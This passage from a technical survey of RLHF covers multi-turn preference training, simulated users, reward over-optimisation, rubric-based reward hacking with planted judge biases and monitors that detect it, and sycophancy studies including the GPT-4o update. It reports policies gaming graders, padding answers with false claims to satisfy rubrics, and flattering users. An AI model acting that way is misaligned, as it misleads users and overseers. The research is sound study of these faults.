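With 3-billion-parameter models, RLHF on whole conversations beat RLHF on single turns 82% of the time. A version of MTPO that plays against a blend of the policy and the reference model beat whole-conversation RLHF 86% of the time. With 770-million-parameter models, these win rates were 55% and 71%. So at the smaller size, judging whole conversations helped little by itself, and most of the gain came from using a preference model and self-play.

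Another baseline labelled two replies only after continuing both conversations to the end. According to a smaller judge model, whole-conversation RLHF still beat this baseline 59% of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest that such labels become outdated because the value of a reply depends on what the policy writes next, and the policy changes during training. None of these comparisons involved people, so they measure agreement with language models' preferences.

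### Going back to one turn

A common shortcut is to treat a stored conversation as a long prompt and train only the last reply. The earlier replies then come from another model, so the policy never practises continuing from its own. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, address this with an algorithm called REFUEL:

1. The current policy talks with a simulated user for up to five turns.
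2. The software returns to a random turn, where the policy writes a different reply and continues the conversation to the same length.
3. A reward model scores both finished conversations.
4. The policy trains on the loss below, and the process starts again.

loss = ((1/η) × [log-ratio of y − log-ratio of y′] − [R − R′])²

Here y and y′ are the two replies at the chosen turn, R and R′ are the scores of the finished conversations, and η sets the size of the update. The log-ratios compare the new policy with the one that generated the conversations. The loss resembles IPO's, but its target is η times the difference in scores instead of a constant. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.6 and η is 2, the target gap between the log-ratios is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The odds of writing y instead of y′ would then rise by a factor of e^0.6, about 1.8.

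REFUEL needs no value network because the difference between the two scores is, on average, the difference between the replies' values. A single pair can be misleading, though. In the landlord example with p = 0.75, asking scores 0.3 higher three times out of four and 0.5 lower the rest of the time, so it is better by 0.1 on average.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, with Llama 3.1 70B playing the user. GPT-4 compared the trained policies with the starting model on 500 test prompts. The four policies in this table used the same kind of loss, and the figures are win rates in per cent:

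| Earlier turns in training | Reply trained | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a dataset | Last only | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| From a dataset | Any, scored by how the conversation ended | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| From the current policy | Last only | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| From the current policy (REFUEL) | Any, scored by how the conversation ended | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

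The policy in the first row started well but lost its whole advantage by the fifth turn. Changing either the source of the earlier turns or the choice of reply prevented most of that decline. The differences among the other three rows are less certain, since each win rate is based on 500 prompts and has a standard error of about two points.

Gao and colleagues emphasise that their 8-billion-parameter model did better than Llama 3.1 70B in long conversations. Their model led at the fourth and fifth turns, but Llama led at the first three and had the higher average, 61.2%.

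Another test used questions that people had written, taken in a fixed order from Anthropic's dialogues. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons, and the best alternative won 80.2%. The questions didn't depend on the model's replies, so a clarifying question would never have received an answer, and the test couldn't reward asking one.

### Looking ahead with simulated users

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, estimate a reply's value by simulating what happens after it:

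1. A model writes several replies to the same message.
2. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, who has a goal such as a particular finished article. It continues the conversation after each reply for up to two more turns, three separate times.
3. Each continuation gets a score for how well the task went, plus a language model's rating of how interactive the assistant was, minus a charge for length.
4. The average of the three scores is the reply's reward.
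5. Replies with high and low rewards form preference pairs for DPO, or PPO uses the rewards directly.

The score for a continuation is

task success + interactivity − min(λ × tokens, 1)

For example, working code scores 1. If interactivity is 0.8, the conversation has 1,200 tokens and λ is 0.0005, the total is 1 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.2.

In one of the paper's cases, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into tokens. One reply gave complete code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asked about the requirements. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Scoring task success alone gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. With two turns of look-ahead, the question received a much higher reward.

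Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask clarifying questions. With online DPO, the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11.0% to 13.0%, and accuracy on mathematics from 12.5% to 16.5%. The paper reports an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance, but these absolute gains are only 2 and 4 percentage points. Interactivity in document editing rose from 62 to 92 out of 100, but the training reward included interactivity. On documents, looking ahead also worked better than applying the same kinds of reward to the immediate reply.

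The trained model sometimes asked for clarification when it didn't need to. On another benchmark, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

This tendency may come partly from the simulated user, which was instructed to make vague requests early on and to provide details whenever the assistant asked for them. In the landlord example, that sets p to 1, so asking is always the better choice.

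The study with real users is the most important evidence for CollabLLM. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant over at least eight turns. The researchers report a 17.6% increase in satisfaction. About 57% of people using CollabLLM gave their document one of the top ratings, compared with 39% of those using the original model. CollabLLM users finished 10.4% faster than people using the original model and 15.6% faster than people using the model that was only prompted to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones. Still, some participants complained that CollabLLM made them repeat information.

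The study didn't include a model trained on immediate rewards, so it shows only that people liked the result of the training as a whole. The evidence that looking ahead was responsible comes from simulations.

### How faithful simulated users are

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language models acting as users with 451 real people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of assistants that use tools. It reports that simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than people did, and that models with greater general capability didn't reliably simulate people more faithfully.

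A language model used as a judge may not detect the difference between simulated users and people. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a judge gave simulated users an average score of 0.851 and the users in a reference set of dialogues 0.772. *ToolTurns* attributes part of this gap to longer conversations, which the scoring favoured, and part to the simulated users being wordier and more cooperative. A high score from such a judge is therefore weak evidence that a simulator behaves like a person.

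Which reply is better can depend on how often users answer the model's questions. If real users answer the landlord question only half the time, asking is worth 0.5 and the draft is worth 0.6. A model trained with a simulated user who always answers would still learn to ask.

Some researchers now train the simulator as well. *TRACER* (2026) fine-tunes it on real dialogues, then uses reinforcement learning to make simulated conversations follow the course of the matching human ones. Its simulated users can also drop out of a conversation. *MUSE* (2026) uses a reward model to score each simulated message against the user's profile and averages the scores over the session, though a session with a high average can still contain a message that no person would write. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) trains both sides of the conversation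 with DPO.

A simulator that matches past conversations may still fail on new ones. As the assistant changes, the simulator has to react to replies unlike those in its training data, much as a reward model has to score unfamiliar responses. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) notes that developers need to check a simulator's accuracy on these unfamiliar replies.

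### Late effects and their cost

CollabLLM's two-turn window misses any benefit of a reply that appears six turns later. A longer window could capture it, but the simulations already require a lot of computation. A five-turn conversation with two candidate replies per turn, three continuations per reply and two turns per continuation requires up to 5 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 60 simulated exchanges. REFUEL generates at most two conversations per comparison, but each comparison gives information about only one turn.

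*MIMESIS* (2026) tries to get more information from each conversation. It keeps a trained user simulator fixed and trains the assistant with GRPO on groups of complete conversations. It also turns the simulated user's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies. These notes give the assistant some guidance on which turn went wrong, but their quality depends on the quality of the simulator.

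### Rewards for keeping people talking

None of these methods ensures that the reward reflects what the user wants. In a second test by Shani and colleagues, the policy played a car dealer and was judged on the sale price, not the customer's satisfaction. MTPO, trained only on preferences derived from prices, reached an average of 58.6, about the same as the 58.4 reached by ordinary reinforcement learning on the price itself.

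The easiest outcome to measure for a chatbot is whether people keep using it. Jaques and colleagues trained separate policies, each on a single signal. The policy rewarded for longer conversations had a total rating of 13.6 and the one rewarded for positive sentiment 15.4, although the margins of error overlap. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes* trains a model in a mental-health setting to predict a user's further messages or return within a set number of days. This signal doesn't distinguish between people who come back because the conversations help and those who may come back because they don't and the problem remains.

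A policy rewarded for every message in the landlord example would get the most reward by asking its questions one at a time. Wu and colleagues' reward discourages this by penalizing length, but the penalty is capped at 1. For mathematics, the conversation reaches that cap at 2,000 tokens, and further text adds no penalty. The trained model's own replies in those conversations averaged about 2,400 tokens.

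## When the reward rises and quality falls

Over-optimisation occurs when further gains in reward reduce the real quality of a model's output. The reward keeps rising during training, but scores on separate tests of quality peak and then decline. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, describes this as the recurring pattern in RLHF training runs. The policy may have learned to write long, confident answers that are no more helpful, or to repeat rare tokens that the reward model scores highly.

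### Why selection favours errors

Suppose each response's score is its true quality plus an independent error. The highest-scoring responses will then tend to be both good and overrated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of this effect. If quality and error both follow a bell curve with an average of zero,

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

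When quality and scoring error have equal variances, a response that scores 2 has an expected quality of only 1. Training that favours high scores therefore improves quality by half as much as it raises the score.

Errors of this kind can't make quality fall, because a higher score still means higher expected quality. Quality falls when the errors grow as the policy moves away from the responses that raters judged. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model whose training data always had longer answers as the better ones. The model learns to score length, and the policy keeps adding text after the extra text has stopped helping. Both effects are forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

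### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracking real quality through many training runs would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human judges with a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, the one the gold model scored higher was labelled as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on up to 90,000 of these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

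The gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold reward:

best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how soon the proxy's errors offset that improvement. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward is 0.8 at d = 1 and peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples per prompt. By d = 5 the reward is back to zero, the starting model's level. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1).

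The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then checked it on a new experiment with up to 60,000. It fit the new results too, which is stronger evidence than a fit to the data used to choose it. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope would be infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More labels also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the number of labels brought a substantial improvement that four passes through the same labels did not. The policy's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

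Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to damage it. The number of nats that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

These results depend on a gold model of the same general design as the proxies, and real people may disagree with a reward model in ways that another reward model doesn't. The experiment also treats the labels as correct by definition. If raters had been fooled, as they were by the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, the gold reward would have risen as the mistake became more common.

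DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO-style methods, with a typical error half that of a quadratic curve.

### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

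Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

√(smaller of ln M and K)

The argument assumes that response quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so the best of m random responses is about σ√(2 ln m) above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest, so they can't be used to find anything better than the best of 2M responses. A separate argument shows that a policy whose divergence from the original is at most K nats can gain at most σ√(2K) in quality. The sensible limit on divergence therefore grows with ln M, and ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more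 nats.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 pairs and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. But ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, and the difference from the formula wasn't statistically significant for that proxy. The evidence is therefore stronger for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact curve. The researchers used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted existing samples instead of training a policy.

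### Fooling the grader

Rubrics replace an overall score with specific criteria, which should leave less room for error. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. Two runs used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, a cheap model that agreed with stronger judges on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The other two used GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with them on about 92% in both subjects.

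A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but took no part in training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the grader had started crediting since the previous check. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
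| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some credits appear or disappear by chance because the policy writes a new response each time, so the trend is more informative than the level. With the weak grader, the reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same increase in false credits in medicine.

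HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, served as an outside check. The policy trained with the weak grader scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its improvement.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion, such as naming a drug when the criterion also asked for the dose. In another 35%, the grader credited something the response implied but never stated. In the rest, the response covered the right topic without making the required claim.

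The panel sometimes makes mistakes, which may account for some of the strong grader's "false" credits. On a separate set of responses marked by human experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. GPT-4o-mini was only four to six points behind on a 100-point measure. This small gap suggests that ordinary accuracy tests understate how badly a weak grader can perform once a policy trains against it. Mahmoud and colleagues did only one run in each setting, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs.

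### Satisfying the rubric with a worse answer

A policy can also exploit a rubric that the grader applies correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the original model's medical answers with those of the policy trained with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

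The judges without rubrics scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by 1.02.

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, while only about 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. Although it is easy to list what a good answer should contain, nobody can list every way an answer might mislead. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of nine facts and one point for containing no errors. An answer with five of the facts and no errors scores 6/10. If the policy adds three more facts and a false statement, the score rises to 8/10.

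The training results fit this explanation. The policy went from meeting 27.6% of the "include this" criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share it met of the criteria for correctness and omissions fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became longer and contained more false claims. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't test rebalanced rubrics.

The judges without rubrics weren't neutral either. They had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the original model's shorter answers. A patient might weigh completeness differently. The 78.4% figure shows a conflict between two standards of quality, and people would have to say which is closer to what they want.

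### Planting a bias in the judge

In an ordinary run, it is hard to tell which of a judge's biases the policy is exploiting, or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one bias at a time. One language model graded each response against its rubric, and another checked for a chosen feature. The reward was

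rubric score + 0.5 if the feature is present

The features that earned a bonus were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the response itself. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench. They considered reward hacking to have started once the bonus had pushed the reward clearly above the rubric score and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

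The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations:

| Training data | Planted bias | Step when hacking began | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
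| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

The top three rows show scores on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, and the others show scores on HealthBench. Without a planted bias, training raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Every biased run ended with a lower score than the unbiased run on the same benchmark, and self-praise lowered scores the most on both.

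The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps, with values above 1 meaning it was more common in successful ones. On both datasets, the policy exploited a bias sooner when its odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the real task reinforces a feature that accompanies good answers, so the policy produces it more often and soon receives the bonus. In the two combinations without hacking, the feature may have been too rare for the policy to find by chance. Six runs are limited evidence for a general rule, but if the pattern holds, the most dangerous biases would be those hardest to distinguish from quality early in training.

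Format spread more slowly than the other features after the policy discovered it. When asked for each feature, the starting model produced the format correctly 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time.

Some of the damage would not have shown up on a benchmark judged by a language model. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy trained on instructions scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. The researchers think the benchmark's judge may share the preferences the policy learned to exploit.

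A fixed bonus for a single feature is cruder than a real judge's biases. The "clean" rubric score also came from a language model with its own biases.

### KL penalties and early stopping

The KL penalty is the standard protection against over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect as stopping training early. In their PPO runs, policies that had moved the same distance from the initial policy received the same gold reward whatever the size of the penalty, although penalised policies received more proxy reward. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings, and they tested only one size of policy and reward model. Mahmoud and colleagues also used a small KL penalty in all their runs, but the false credits still increased.

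To stop at the right time, a developer needs some measure of quality other than the training reward, which in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs was highest at or near the end. Regular checks by a panel of strong judges are expensive, so the researchers propose a test that uses only the policy. The policy writes ten responses to a prompt with the rubric included in its instructions. The software then calculates

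gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with the rubric

The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the responses the policy writes without seeing the rubric become more like those it would write if it could see the rubric. In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But the test compares the policy with responses written to satisfy the rubric, so it probably can't detect faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

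Training logs can also provide a warning. Wang and colleagues gave a language-model agent the prompts, responses, rubrics and total rewards, but not the planted bonus. The agent's best version identified the start of hacking in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps and a maximum of 82. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step separately, missed three of the six.

Stopping early preserves the best policy that a run has produced. It can't make that policy any better, which takes a more accurate reward.

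### Reward-model ensembles

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and uses the average or the lowest score. If four models have independent errors with equal variance, averaging their scores cuts the error variance to a quarter. In the earlier example, where quality and error had equal variance, a response that scored 2 had an expected quality of 1. If 2 were instead the average score from four such models, the expected quality would be 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6.

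Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to make some of the same errors. If the raters liked invented links, every model in the ensemble may learn to score them highly, and neither the average nor the lowest score would reveal the mistake. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation, including one by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that they "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. The developer also has to train and run the extra models.

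### Fresh labels

New comparisons of the policy's latest responses can correct the errors that it has started to exploit. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a developer trains a new reward model at each of k equal stages, and the policy moves a distance d/k in each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d × (α − β ln d + β ln k)

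With k stages, fresh labels therefore add βd ln k. If β = 0.2 and d = 5, four stages add about 1.4, and going to eight adds another 0.7. The benefit is largest when the policy moves a long way and the reward model is easy to exploit.

The researchers calculated this result without testing it experimentally, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short. Fresh labels also leave the α term unchanged, so random errors in the scores still waste part of the training. Anthropic's weekly updates, described earlier, followed this approach, but its comparison of old and new data wasn't designed to measure over-optimisation.

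### Stronger graders

The strong grader prevented most of the false credits in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment and also reduced the damage from incomplete rubrics. According to the judges without rubrics, training with the weak grader lowered overall quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong grader. Even in science, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model.

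Price limits the use of this remedy. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. They therefore kept GPT-4o-mini as the grader for training, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for periodic checks, and changed how the rubric produces the reward.

### Rubric dropout

If every training step rewards the same criteria, a shortcut that satisfies one of them earns reward every time. Rubric dropout removes a random share of the criteria at each step, always leaving at least three. The same remaining criteria apply to all responses to a prompt, so GRPO can still compare the responses fairly.

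Suppose one response leads its group by 3 points because of a single criterion with a weight of 3, and another leads by 3 because of three criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 1.5. But the first lead is either 3 or 0, with a standard deviation of 1.5, while the second has a standard deviation of 0.87. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for responses that depend on one criterion, which may slow the learning of shortcuts. The researchers offer this as an intuition and haven't established that it explains their results.

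They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific rubrics and tested them on different benchmarks. When no rubric criteria were dropped, the expensive judge's medical score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap grader's score kept rising to 72%. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, dropping about half the criteria raised the expensive judge's score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Gains were less consistent for the smaller models, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained nothing in medicine with about half the criteria dropped.

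Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the largest model lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with it. The peaks were close (31.2% and 31.5% in medicine, 67.5% and 69.8% in science), so a developer who can recognise the peak and stop there would gain much less from dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave worse results than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

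Many rubrics contain near-duplicates. If two criteria both reward a tidy summary and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved results further in both subjects and at every model size. But giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most lowered the medical score to 27.0%, below the result with no intervention. Yang and colleagues suggest that the policy may be learning to exploit those criteria. They ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

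### Repairing rubrics before training

Dropout leaves the rubric's omissions in place. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find them before training starts. Their system, RubricArmor, repeats this procedure for up to seven rounds:

1. A language model writes a bad response that meets every criterion in the current rubric.
2. Another model confirms that the response has a serious defect.
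3. A third model revises the rubric so that it covers the defect.
4. The grader marks the bad response again. If it now loses points and a reviewer approves the changes, the system keeps the new rubric.

In one of the paper's examples, a rubric checks only whether the answer names Paris as the capital of France. A response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds a criterion about the city's location.

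On nine sets of preference pairs, the repaired rubrics identified the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in a single attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing out the bad responses. The repairs added few criteria, raising the average from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark.

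The researchers then trained three small Qwen models with the rubrics. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, though some leads were narrow. With Qwen3-4B, for example, it scored 42.4 on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, compared with 42.2 for the best alternative and 40.0 for the untrained model.

These results show better rubrics and somewhat better policies, but they are only indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The researchers didn't track the training reward against an independent measure of quality, so a policy might still have found gaps in the rubrics that the attacking model missed. A model that wrongly confirms a defect can also introduce a bad criterion. The repairs take many model calls per rubric, but the developer makes them only once, before training.

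## Flattery, length and loss of variety

People often choose replies that agree with them, run long or use familiar phrasing, and a policy trained on those choices produces more replies like these. Stronger graders and fresh labels correct a reward model's mistakes, but they don't help when the reward model correctly predicts that raters will prefer a reply with these faults.

### How a small preference for agreement grows

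Researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy. A sycophantic model might endorse a user's false belief or praise a weak argument because the user wrote it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake 98% of the time. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

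To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons in terms of 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from these features. It was correct on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply raters chose. Raters also tended to prefer more truthful replies.

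No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but optimisation can magnify a preference that small. If raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 56% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula makes its reward higher by ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24. At β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^2.4, or about 11. A model that endorsed a false claim 10% of the time would then endorse it 55% of the time, unless the reward for truthfulness outweighed the reward for agreement.

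Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general condition. If the reference model endorses a user's false belief with probability p, the best policy changes that probability by

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the endorsing replies, m₀ is the same average over the others, and Z is the average over all replies. The change is small when p is near zero, so a model that is sure of its facts is fairly safe. With a strong KL penalty, only the average rewards matter. With a weak one, a few very high-scoring replies can decide the result.

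Suppose the reference model endorses the belief 30% of the time and every correction scores 0.5. Nine endorsements in ten score 0, but the tenth is persuasive enough to score 2, so endorsements average 0.2. At β = 2, training lowers the share of endorsements to 28%. At β = 0.2, it raises the share to 99%. A developer who checked only the average scores would expect less sycophancy in both cases.

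Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this changed the policy's behaviour in every configuration they tried. Their remedy lowers the reward for agreeing replies just enough to stop sycophancy from rising above the reference model's level. It requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and it should apply only when the user is wrong, which is hard to establish outside factual questions.

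Sharma and colleagues found that optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the reward model picked the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies adopted fewer of the user's wrong answers. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the policy increasingly tailored its feedback to what the user liked and repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem, though it had done both to some extent before that stage. The reward model chose less sycophantic replies if the conversation it scored began with a request for truthful answers. It could therefore evidently distinguish many of the truthful replies, but it didn't always score them higher without that request.

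The researchers also generated sycophantic replies to 266 common misconceptions, choosing the most convincing of 4,096 samples for each. Claude 2's reward model scored these above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic replies, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also chose the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

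These crowdworkers were judging replies to somebody else's misconception, so the false replies persuaded them without flattering them. Fact-checking would fix such errors, but it wouldn't stop a rater from preferring a reply because it takes the rater's side.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

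The update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable replies. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

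A useful signal can make a model more flattering if it has too much weight in the total reward. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.4 above a flattering one, and users' ratings score the flattering reply 0.6 above the honest one. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the honest reply leads by 0.32 − 0.12 = 0.20. If the two have equal weight, the flattering reply leads by 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. OpenAI published neither the reward weights nor a test that removed one change at a time, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings.

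OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, though none of those it used to decide whether to launch checked for sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it. But that test measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the behaviour that the new reward encouraged was likely to score well on it too. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

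The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about the model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, though the latter should help only if people come to regret having been flattered.

### How common sycophancy is now

Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or the claim needs qualifying. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore labelled the validity of each claim before measuring agreement. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to draw out sycophancy. The share of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so some developers have nearly eliminated the fault on this test. These rates don't estimate how often models agree inappropriately in ordinary use.

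On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% for the most open users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the overall rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus.

The language of a conversation can also affect sycophancy. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model gave up 63–64% of its correct answers under pressure in English but only 10–25% in Japanese, while a GPT model resisted the pressure in every language. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested three small commercial models from 2024 and found that they agreed with users' opinions less than earlier models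 had, but more often declined to take a side. A measure that counts only agreement would treat this only as an improvement, even when the user wanted a clear answer.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy doesn't measure whether users perceive a model's replies as sycophantic.

### Is preference training to blame?

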